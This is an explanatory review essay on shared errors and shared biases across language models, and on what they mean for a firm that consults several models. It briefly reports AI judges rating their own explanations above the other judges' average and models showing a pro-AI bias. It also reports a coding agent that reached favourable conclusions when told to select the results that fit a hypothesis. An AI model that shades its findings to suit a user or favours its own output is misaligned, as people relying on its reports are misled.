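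The cause of this pattern is also unclear. Good models may have learned everything easy, so that their remaining mistakes are on questions with a very tempting wrong option. Faulty questions would have the same effect, because if the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same "error". Accurate models would then look more alike than they are.

### How the baseline changes the result

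Excess agreement is how much more often models agree than they would if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the rate expected under independence depends on choices the researcher makes. The paper reanalyses leaderboard data from the study of 350 models, which Garg also co-wrote.

A simple baseline for how often two models are both right or both wrong uses only their accuracy. If each is right on 75% of questions and their errors are independent, this happens on 62.5% of questions (0.75² + 0.25²). But it may happen more often because some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software.

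Jo and colleagues therefore estimated how hard each question was, using a method from educational testing called item response theory:

chance of a right answer = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers applied this formula to each answer option separately, so it also allowed for wrong options that are especially tempting. Kim and colleagues' baseline had assumed every wrong option was equally likely. With difficulty included, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

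The amount of excess agreement a study finds also depends on which models it includes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost none, although those models presumably have a lot in common. It appeared only as they added models from other developers. If every model in a study fails on the same questions, researchers using this method will count those questions as hard, because they have no different models to show otherwise. Monoculture therefore becomes harder to detect as more of the models share the same errors.

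Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any set of answers look independent. They advise researchers to decide in advance what the baseline should explain, and to check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. On Helm, they can't tell whether the models are independent or all alike. On Hugging Face, they conclude that some monoculture exists, because the models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who built them and from what, rather than which subjects they were good at.

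Multiple-choice tests can also create similarities between models that are unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined 24 models and found that the largest common pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the preference followed the letters. Most of the pattern came from a single small Llama model, and part of the rest came from two pairs of near-duplicate models. One unusual model or a few near-duplicates can therefore distort an average across a whole collection.

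This objection matters more for explaining why models share errors than for judging how much a second model will help a firm. If models A and B both misstate a Vietnamese regulation, B has not caught A's error, whether they got it wrong because the question was hard or because they learned from the same page.

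## Errors that every model in a panel makes

If all four of the refrigerator firm's models get a question wrong, the director has no right answer to choose from. The co-failure rate β is the share of questions on which this happens. It limits every method that returns one of the panel's own answers, such as a majority vote, a router, or a cascade, which asks a cheap model first and turns to an expensive one only when the cheap one seems unsure:

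highest possible accuracy = 1 − β

The proof takes one step. On a share β of the questions every available answer is wrong, so the method returns a wrong answer whichever one it picks. Statisticians knew this limit long before language models existed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses it to work out in advance how much a firm could gain by combining models:

largest possible gain over the best model = share of questions the best model gets wrong − β

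Suppose the firm tries its four models on 200 past questions with known answers. Model A does best and gets 30 wrong (15%), and all four models are wrong on 10 questions (5%). A perfect method of choosing among their answers would be right 95% of the time, 10 percentage points more often than A. It would have to pick the right answer on all 20 questions that A missed and another model got right. With only 200 questions, the true rate at which all four models are wrong (β) could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

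A small β therefore leaves room for improvement, but a real method may achieve little of it. In the test of Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues, β was only 1.6%, but the majority vote still fell far short of the limit. Few of the five questions that all 15 models missed look like simple gaps in legal knowledge. In two, the right option was "both" or "none". Another depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one asked when criminal law begins to protect a life, a point on which legal doctrine is divided.

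The limit does not apply to a person who reads four wrong answers and works out a fifth.

### Why pairwise correlation does not reveal β

A firm with two models can calculate β from their error rates and the correlation ρ between their errors, because these determine how often both are wrong. With three or more models, the error rates and the ρ for each pair are not enough to calculate β. Chen proves this with three models that are each wrong on half of all questions. Their errors are independent in every pair, so ρ is zero for each pair. The table divides the questions into four equal groups and lists the models that get each group wrong.

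| Group of questions | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two of the four groups, and each pair is wrong together on exactly one. That is a quarter of the questions, as it would be if the two models' errors were independent (½ × ½). But β, the share of questions that all three models get wrong, is 0 in the first panel and 1/4 in the second. If the three models' errors were fully independent, β would be 1/8 (½ × ½ × ½). Comparing the models two at a time cannot distinguish these three cases.

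The difference matters to someone who trusts unanimous answers. If these are yes-or-no questions, all three panels are unanimous on a quarter of them. The unanimous answers are always right in the first panel, always wrong in the second, and right half the time in the third, where errors are fully independent. Under majority voting, the second panel does better than the first. Its majority is right on 75% of questions, while the first panel's is right on only 25%, because two of its three models are wrong on each of the other groups. A low β means that at least one model usually has the right answer, but the others may outvote it.

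Real models are unlikely to fall into such neat patterns. Chen's other argument is closer to what a firm might meet. Suppose that a share π of questions is so hard that every model fails, and that on the rest each of m models errs independently with probability α:

β = π + (1 − π) × αᵐ

If π is 5% and α is 20%, β is 8.8% for two models and 5.2% for four, and adding more models can't bring it below 5%. In a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations, β falls towards zero as the panel grows, so the calculation underestimates β by a larger factor for larger panels.

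### How often 67 models all fail

Chen measured β on up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. MATH-500 and MATH-Hard contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Task | Models | Questions that all models got wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
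| MATH-Hard | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA, written answers | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |

The intervals are wide because each rate is based on only a few questions. The best single model answered 83.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly, and perfect selection among the models' answers could have added 11.2 points.

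The two GPQA rows are the most useful for a firm because they cover the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% on the questions and models common to both tests, and there were now questions that no model answered correctly. Guessing explains part of this. If 18 models guessed at random among four options, all 18 would be wrong on only about 0.6% of questions (0.75¹⁸). Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide ignorance that all the models share. A firm's question about entering Vietnam comes without options, so the rate for written answers is probably the better guide.

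The 12.7% also depends on how the written answers were marked. Five judge models decided by majority vote. β would have been 24.1% if an answer had needed approval from all five, and 3.8% if it had needed approval from only one.

For MATH-500, the β predicted from the correlations was 2.1%, but the rate Chen measured was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Using a separate correlation for each pair of models raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The gap was absent for two models and widened as Chen added more, which is consistent with the argument about very hard questions. An earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable measure of correlation and put the ratio at 32, which shows how sensitive such comparisons are to the method.

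Even the factor of 2.5 may be too high. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave Qwen3-235B twelve tries at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and it solved 98.6% of them at least once, leaving seven unsolved. It must therefore have solved at least 10 of the 17 problems that all 67 of Chen's models, including a Qwen3-235B model, supposedly missed. Stricter marking or answers cut short seem likelier to explain those misses than bad luck across 67 models. With seven failures instead of 17, β would be 2.1%, the same as the prediction, although marking the answers again would also change the correlations.

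Faulty questions can inflate β as well. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six sets of physics questions and found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or marking mistakes in all six. In many cases the model's solution was correct and the reference was not. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an easy way to find such faults. The researchers rechecked every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong answer keys in a high-school exam. A firm that measures β on its own past cases should read the ones that every model failed before concluding that the models were wrong.

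### Why routers gain so little

Chen also tested how much of the possible gain a router could achieve. On a mix of mostly easy questions, with a pool of 15 models, a trained router was right 90.6% of the time and the best single model 90.1%. Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best single model. When GPT-5 mini acted as the router, it read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, and it picked the same model every time. Chen had not stored the question texts for the 67-model tests, so could not train a router on them.

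Other researchers found somewhat larger gains. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 33 models and 21 datasets. Several of the methods, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model in that comparison averaged 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and a perfect selector 91.6%. The best router achieved about a sixth of the possible gain over the best single model.

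*The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods and found that many reached similar accuracy, well short of perfect selection. More training data and larger components added only 1.24 points on average. The paper suggests that this is because a router has to predict which model will succeed before any of them has tried the question, and the question's wording reveals little about that. Someone who compares finished answers has more information, but must run every model on every question.

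### When independent answers agree

Liu's study is much more favourable to panels. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate answers to each question. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each answered the question once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. Liu selected the candidate that matched the most of these independent answers and compared this method with self-consistency on the same twelve candidates.

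On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, self-consistency was right on 36.7% of questions and the panel's choice on 56.7%. The 20-point gain is imprecise because it amounts to only six of 30 questions, but both methods were tested on the same questions, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001). No selector could have done better, because Qwen's twelve candidates per question included a right answer for only 17 of the 30. When Qwen scored its own candidates instead, the choice was right on only 30% of questions.

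The gains were smaller on other benchmarks, at 7.2 points on mathematics olympiad problems, 1.4 on MATH-500 and 2.6 on GPQA, though the GPQA difference was not statistically clear. When another model wrote the candidates, the gain on AIME was again 20 points.

Self-consistency with 32 Qwen answers per question scored 43.3% on AIME, while four different models answering once each scored 70.0%. The likely reason is that errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.47 on average) than between repeated answers from one model (0.68), though errors from different families were still far from independent.

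### The shared-error floor

β includes questions on which the models are all wrong in different ways. The director would see four conflicting answers there and know that something needed checking. The more dangerous cases are those in which every model gives the same wrong answer. Liu calls the share of such questions the shared-error floor, because no comparison of answers can detect them.

Liu's formula for the floor uses four quantities. M is the number of models, a is their average accuracy, and ρ is their average error correlation. The fourth, s, is the chance that a model which is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer instead of some other one. With k = 1/ρ − 1:

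chance that all are wrong = (1−a)k/k × ((1−a)k+1)/(k+1) × … × ((1−a)k+M−1)/(k+M−1)

shared-error floor = sᴹ × chance that all are wrong

Take four models that are right 60% of the time, with ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.5. Then k = 1, and:

chance that all are wrong = 0.4/1 × 1.4/2 × 2.4/3 × 3.4/4 = 19%

shared-error floor = 0.5⁴ × 19% = 1.2%

The 19% is β for this panel. On about 18% of questions, all four models are wrong but don't all give the same answer, so comparing their answers would at least show that something was wrong. The floor is very sensitive to s. If one wrong answer were so tempting that s was 0.9, the floor would rise from 1.2% to 12.5%.

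This formula calculates β from pairwise correlation, which Chen proves is impossible in general. Liu makes it possible by assuming that question difficulty follows a particular smooth distribution, the beta distribution. In the three-model example, the formula gives 1/8 for every panel, so its accuracy depends on that assumption.

The predicted floor was fairly accurate, off by 0.9 percentage points on average across seven sets of questions, although Liu had to allow for several tempting wrong answers instead of one. The simple version above was off by 4.6 points, mainly because it predicted 41% for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where the measured floor was 14.3%. The floor was zero on AIME and 3.0% on GPQA. Liu describes shared errors as more of a problem in science than in mathematics, but that contrast is doubtful because the olympiad problems had a floor of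 4.0%, higher than GPQA's.

The 3% floor also understates the risk of trusting a unanimous answer. The four models agreed on only about 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, and six of those answers, nearly a quarter, counted as wrong. On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 85% of problems and right on 99.5% of those. How far to trust a unanimous panel therefore depends heavily on the subject.

Liu examined the six GPQA cases individually. Two were marking faults, in which the models had given the right answer in a different form. In the other four, all the models had followed the same convention or made the same simplification:

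- Asked for a chemical's enthalpy of formation (the heat involved in making it from its elements), they answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, the usual textbook unit. The reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram.
- Asked about an absorption line in light from a distant object, they linked it to a well-known radio signal from hydrogen and answered accordingly. The reference answer was the cold atomic gas between the stars.
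- Asked how many turns a particle makes in a type of accelerator, they set up the calculation in the same way and got 2,500. The reference answer was 3,536.
- Asked to name the product of a chemical reaction, they identified the compound but left out the same details of its three-dimensional arrangement.

The first case is arguably a third marking fault, since Liu describes the two figures as the same quantity in different units. It is also the case most like the errors a firm worries about. All four of the refrigerator maker's models might report profit before tax when the board thinks in terms of profit after tax. None of the figures would be false, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

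Choosing a more varied panel lowers these risks only a little. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible panels of five from their 38 models. In the panels they selected for variety in how the models write, all five members were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100 (interval 0.05 to 0.72) than in equally accurate panels. When all five were wrong, members of the varied panels also gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

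### Two studies with different baselines

Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats the best one, while Liu reports a gain of up to 20 points. These results are compatible because the baselines differ. Chen compares a panel with its best single member, whereas Liu compares a panel with repeated answers from one model, Qwen3-235B, which was probably not the best member. When Liu removed Qwen from the four-model panel on AIME, accuracy rose from 70% to 77%.

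Each study also contains evidence for the other's result. Chen tried every combination of three models from the pool of 15. On average, a majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard set of questions, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. But when Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model, the mixed panel was 2.7 points more accurate on average on the hard set. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically clear. Liu accepts that voting does not beat the strongest member when the models are very unequal. In Liu's programming test, the panel's choice was right 90.9% of the time and the best single model was right 93.3% of the time.

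If the refrigerator firm knows that A is the best model for its kind of question, it should not let B, C and D outvote it. It can still use their answers to decide when to check A's more closely. If it doesn't know which model is best, asking several is a better use of money than asking one repeatedly.

### Testing models with opposite claims

Measuring β or the shared-error floor requires questions with known answers, and a firm seldom has those for the decision it faces. The test of opposite claims by Gorbett and colleagues needs no answer key. It uses complement pairs, which are two claims, exactly one of which is true. The director could use this test on the question of how long Vietnamese shops keep a refrigerator.

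The test misses any shared error in which a model flips the pair, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, because it counts only the pairs on which both models accept both claims:

proven shared errors = pairs on which both models accept both claims / all pairs

Suppose A and B judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the director can be certain that they share an error without knowing anything about refrigerators. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so the director can't prove that they share an error.

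Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better analysis of the same answers could identify the other four. Identifying them would require outside information about Vietnamese shops.

How much the test finds depends on how the models behave. The test caught 71% to 98% of shared errors in the yes-or-no answers of the 15 open models, depending on the set of questions. These rates were high largely because many of the models tended to answer yes to almost anything. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. When they instead used classifiers, trained on both claims of each pair, to judge the claims from the models' internal activity, the test caught as little as 5% of shared errors on one set. Training a model to be consistent removes the contradictions but not necessarily the errors, so a result of zero does not guarantee that two models have different blind spots.

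Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect the hidden errors from the models' internal activity. When it ranked the jointly accepted claims by how suspicious they were, 31% to 48% of the top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. It did much worse on kinds of question it had not been trained on, with its average AUROC falling from 0.82 to about 0.64. Few firms could use the classifier, because providers of commercial chatbots don't normally give customers access to the models' internal activity.

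The director has to write each pair so that the two claims cannot both be true. "Most Vietnamese shops buy their refrigerators new" and "Most Vietnamese shops buy their refrigerators second-hand" would both be false if most shops rented them, but they cannot both be true, so two models that accepted both would share an error. "Three years is a reasonable payback limit" and "Five years is a reasonable payback limit" could both be true, so a model that accepts both has not contradicted itself, and the pair would produce a false alarm.

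The test therefore works better for facts than for conventions or values. If all four models assume a five-year limit, they will accept that a four-year payback is quick enough and reject the opposite claim, so the director will find no contradiction.

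## Shared assumptions in business judgement

Many of the director's most important questions, such as how fast the firm should grow, have no answer key, and the test of opposite claims doesn't help with them. Comparing models doesn't help either if they all lean the same way. Suppose each model's sales forecast for Vietnam has three parts:

forecast = true figure + shared tilt + the model's own tilt

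If the true figure is 1,000 refrigerators and a shared optimistic bias adds 300 to every model's forecast, A might forecast 1,320 and B 1,280. Subtracting one forecast from the other cancels both the true figure and the shared bias, leaving a difference of 40. The director would see two forecasts that nearly match, but both would be about 300 too high.

### Tests that need no answer key

The director can look for a shared bias by changing a fact that should alter the advice. If the forecast profit falls from £1 million a year to £400,000, the investment takes ten years to pay for itself instead of four, and the models should recommend entry much less strongly. If all four still recommend it, something other than the figures is driving their advice. The director can also change a fact that should make no difference, such as the name of the product. Both tests compare each model with itself,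 so they can reveal a bias that all four share.

The director can run a similar check by reversing the options, writing in one conversation that the sales team proposes entering Vietnam and in another that the finance team proposes staying out, with the same figures in both. If every model backs whichever plan is proposed, their agreement is little evidence about whether to enter Vietnam.

A model that always adds 30% to its forecasts would pass these tests because it is consistent. To catch it, the director has to compare the forecasts with human experts' estimates or with later results. The firm could give the models the information it had before earlier expansions and compare their forecasts with the sales that followed. Experts have biases of their own, and luck affects results, so one expert or one past expansion isn't enough.

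### Orders that barely respond to cost

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested models on a standard inventory problem. A seller has to order stock before knowing the demand, and unsold stock is worthless. An extra unit earns the price minus the cost if it sells and loses the cost if it doesn't. The seller should therefore keep adding units until the expected gain and loss balance, which happens when:

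chance that demand is no higher than the order = (price − cost) / price

In the experiment, the price was 12 francs and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. At a cost of 3 francs, the formula gives 75%, so the best order is 225. At a cost of 9 francs, it gives 25%, so the best order is 75. In both cases, people tend to order too close to the average demand of about 150.

Three models from two families played 15 rounds at a time and learned the actual demand after each round. The table shows their average orders alongside figures for people from an earlier experiment.

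| | Cost of 3 francs | Cost of 9 francs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | −150 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | −7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | −7 |
| Llama (8 billion parameters) | 148 | 158 | +11 |
| People | 177 | 134 | −43 |

All three models ordered too little at the low cost and too much at the high one. At the high cost of 9 francs, GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many, compared with 59 for people. The models' orders at that cost were within 17 units of one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Changing the cost does reveal it, because the best order falls by 150 units while the models' orders hardly change.

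The models also reacted more strongly than people to the latest result. After the largest misses, the models moved their next order towards the last round's demand 69% to 100% of the time, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

The pull towards the average did not appear in every case. When demand was skewed by a few very high values, the two GPT models ordered almost exactly the right amount at the low cost. But the best orders under skewed demand were 165 and 135, so a model that always ordered near the middle would have done fairly well.

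Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to the models' architecture because some of it remained when they supplied the formula. But their figures suggest that the formula helped a good deal. In a version with the formula and demand of 901 to 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best order and GPT-4's within 15, although the Llama model's were up to 123 units off. All three models are now old, and newer ones may recognise this textbook problem and solve it. Firms' stock decisions seldom come in textbook form, so firms should still check whether the recommended order changes with cost.

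### A job title that raises the salary

In a more recent study, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models from nine developers to estimate salaries for jobs in American visa records. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They paired jobs that had AI-related titles with jobs that didn't, matching them on year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. They then swapped the titles within each pair and left the other details unchanged. The swap should have made little difference to the estimates.

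An AI-related title raised the estimated salary by 10.17% on average. Part of that increase was reasonable, because the recorded salaries for the AI jobs in these pairs were 2.66% higher than for the others. The remaining excess was about 7.3% (1.1017 / 1.0266 = 1.073).

In the full set of 2,004 jobs, the models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0% and for matched jobs by 3.5%. The gap was in the same direction for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Anyone comparing the models would probably have noticed DeepSeek's high estimates and concluded that the others were sound.

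The salary benchmark is the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for the occupation and area, so it may miss a premium that employers pay for AI skills. Some of the apparent bias could therefore reflect accurate knowledge of the job market.

A second test avoids that problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other awards university programmes had granted, and Trabelsi and colleagues compared the estimates with official counts. Relative to those counts, estimates for AI programmes were 28% higher than estimates for similar computing programmes (95% interval 13% to 46%). The difference again favoured AI in all 11 models.

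The researchers also asked for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. None of the 100 questions mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. It was in 99% of the lists about start-ups and 41% of those about investments. Nobody knows what the right share would be, and the researchers asked for the current "top" or "most promising" options, which may favour a fashionable subject.

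A firm can easily repeat the title swap. If the director asks which of five projects to fund, all four models might rank "AI demand forecasting" first. The director could then rename it "statistical demand forecasting", keep the costs and savings the same, and ask again to see whether it ranks lower.

### Three models that nearly always say Buy

Models' judgements can also be checked against later events. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. A call counted as right if the price had moved in the predicted direction about a trading month later.

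In 189 cases, all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day. All three calls were Buy in 97.0% of the cases in calm markets and 95.6% of those after the market had fallen. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three amounted to only 1.03 effective votes. The majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as the average model, whereas three independent models of that accuracy would have reached 64.9%. The correlation adds little to the finding that the calls matched, because two models that make the same call on the same stock and day must be right or wrong together.

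Even so, the unanimous Buys contained some information. In calm markets they were right 61.9% of the time, when 53.2% of all the price changes in the data were rises. After a fall, the figures were 69.0% and 61.9%. Zhang uses a simple model to show how a stronger tilt would remove that advantage. Each AI model says Buy when:

shared signal + shared bullish tilt + the model's own noise > 0

If the tilt is strong enough, every model rates every stock a Buy, and a unanimous Buy is right exactly as often as prices rise. The refrigerator firm can check for the same problem by giving its panel 20 old expansion proposals, including some that the board was right to reject. If all four models recommend 19 of them, their support for the Vietnam expansion is weak evidence in its favour.

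Comparing the three models on a single stock would almost never have exposed the tilt. Comparing hundreds of their calls would have revealed more, because Sells made up 1.8% of Claude's calls, 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's. A director who sees that one model gives negative answers far more often than another can tell that their standards differ, but not which standard is right. DeepSeek's calls were right more often than Claude's in calm markets (55.8% against 48.1%), but the two did about equally well after a fall.

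The unanimity is probably overstated. Zhang did not count a Hold as a call, so a day with two Buys and a Hold dropped out of the comparison. The data also come from one person's trading system, cover mostly technology stocks and include only one major sell-off.

### How similar open-ended answers are

Businesses often want ideas from a model rather than a number or a verdict. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions drawn from real chatbot use, and gives detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each question 50 times. The researchers measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

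Jiang and colleagues found that the same model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers warn that combining models may not give real variety if their training overlaps.

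These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this. Answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so even those with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two models may therefore be very weak evidence that they share ideas. The original study still shows some convergence, because its pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study collected answers from people, so it is unknown whether people's answers would have varied more.

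The two papers also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues put nearly the same request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, and found 37 different comparisons, with one dominant and many rare. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

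If four models each chose a river 80.5% of the time, independently of one another, all four would do so in 42% of cases (0.805⁴). A director who asks four models for the best new market could easily get the same answer from all four. Asking each model for several options might reveal more possibilities. In the metaphor test, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered more than one. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

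### Differences in severity

Models differ noticeably in how strictly they judge. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company Visa, tested five models from different developers. Each model explained what makes a merchant a low or high risk for problems such as fraud and refunds. It then scored all five explanations, including its own, out of 10, so the study measured how strictly the models judged explanations, not merchants.

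The researchers compared each score with the average from the other four judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanation 0.77 points above that average, and Grok 4 scored its own 0.71 above. GPT-5.1 scored its own 0.33 below, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.31 below. Hiding the models' names reduced these gaps by about a quarter on average but reversed none of them.

Comparing the AI judges with one another could not reveal whether they were too generous as a group. Wang and colleagues prove that, for each explanation, the differences between each judge's score and the average of the others' always add up to zero. If all five judges gave half a point too much, every difference would be zero. The researchers found the shared leniency only when 26 payments experts scored the same explanations and the AI judges' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than the experts'.

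GPT-5.1 seemed harsh compared with the other models, but its score for its own explanation was only 0.01 points below the experts' average. A model that disagrees with the others may therefore be the closest to expert opinion, which is another reason not to discard a dissenting answer.

The study also checked the models against four years of payment data. Each model had named example merchant categories for five levels of risk, and four of the five rankings matched the recorded risks reasonably well (correlations of 0.56 to 0.77). All five put grocery stores in the lowest level. But some models put categories with little recorded risk in the highest level, and a firm could find this mistake only by checking the records.

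### Choices that people leave to the AI

Several studies suggest that what models share depends on how much people leave for them to decide. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 online data-science contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of these programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 91.9% in May 2026.

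The wording of the code also became more alike, especially in variable names and in the routine steps of loading data and drawing charts. Neither the overall approach to the problem nor the choice of machine-learning methods changed significantly. Burtch suggests that contestants tell the AI which method to use but leave the details to it, so the details converge, though the study had no data on what contestants asked for. Contests also reward people for standing out, so approaches may converge more in ordinary office work. The study covered people using AI and did not compare models directly.

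The payback limit in the Vietnam example resembles the seed because the director never specified it. Unlike a seed, which is harmless, the limit determined the recommendation.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, left nearly all the work to AI. They asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied. Each agent completed the task 20 times, planning the analysis and then writing and running the code. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams.

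The paper concludes that Codex matched the variety of human methods and Claude Code exceeded it. That is true of the number of estimates, but by the paper's own similarity measure, Codex's analyses varied less than the human teams' did. The measure is the share of choices made in either of two analyses that appear in both. Typical pairs of Codex analyses scored 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for pairs from human teams and for pairs from Claude Code. The two agents' analyses also resembled each other (0.55) more than either agent's resembled the human teams' (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

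Comparing the agents would have exposed some of their choices. For example, Claude Code's main analysis combined the number of immigrants living in a country with the number arriving each year, while Codex analysed the two separately. But both agents tended to study a narrow set of countries. Only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the human teams, so comparing the two agents would probably not have revealed that omission.

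The agents also differed in how easily an instruction could sway their conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told them to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code concluded in its favour in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates hardly changed. In most of those runs, it had not decided in advance what would count as support. Codex's favourable conclusions rose only from 3 to 5. Merely telling the agents that they believed immigration reduced support had little effect on either. So if the director's question shows that the chief executive wants to enter Vietnam, one model may go along with that more readily than another.

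### Where models tend to differ and where they agree

In these studies, models more often shared the direction of a bias than its size. They favoured AI, buying, average stock levels and generous marks, but some did so much more strongly than others. A panel can therefore show that one model is more optimistic than the rest, but the most restrained model will look neutral even though it may share the bias.

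Models seem to differ most in how readily they say no, how strictly they mark work, how far they follow a user's wishes and which of several accepted methods they choose. Using a payback limit is probably one such method, so comparing models is a reasonable way to detect it.

The models seem more likely to share enthusiasm for a popular technology, a preference for action, the most obvious idea and a habit of leaving out less familiar cases. They may also share the belief that the refrigerator firm should expand at all. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies asked models whether a company should grow. The division between shared and differing assumptions is also tentative, because the inventory study covered only two model families and the many-analyst study only two agents. The director can test for the belief in expansion by giving the panel a version of the proposal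 in which staying in the home market is plainly the better investment.

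## What happens when models read one another's answers

In the checks described so far, each model answers alone and the director compares the results. Many products now pass one model's answer to another before anyone sees it. This can correct mistakes, but it can also remove the disagreement the director wanted to find.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement shows separate answers side by side. Microsoft's Researcher tool does this with a feature called Model Council, which puts the same question to GPT and Claude, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them contributes. If D alone advises against entering Vietnam, the director still receives D's full report and can miss its advice only by relying on a summary that understates it.

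In a review, one model checks another's draft. Researcher also has a review mode, Critique, in which GPT writes and Claude checks accuracy, completeness and citations. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reports that Critique is the default when users leave model choice on automatic. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* reports that Microsoft puts the gain from Critique at 13.8% on a benchmark for research reports. A review can also keep a minority answer from being written. If A drafts and D reviews, D checks A's sums and sources, but nobody asks D whether to enter Vietnam, so the three-year payback limit may never come up.

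In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. A minority answer can disappear during revision. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a debate about a psychology question in which the researchers had set up two of three models to argue for a wrong answer. The third model began with the right answer but switched after the other two challenged it. A model that merged the answers then also got the question wrong. Someone who read only the last round would have found no model defending the right answer.

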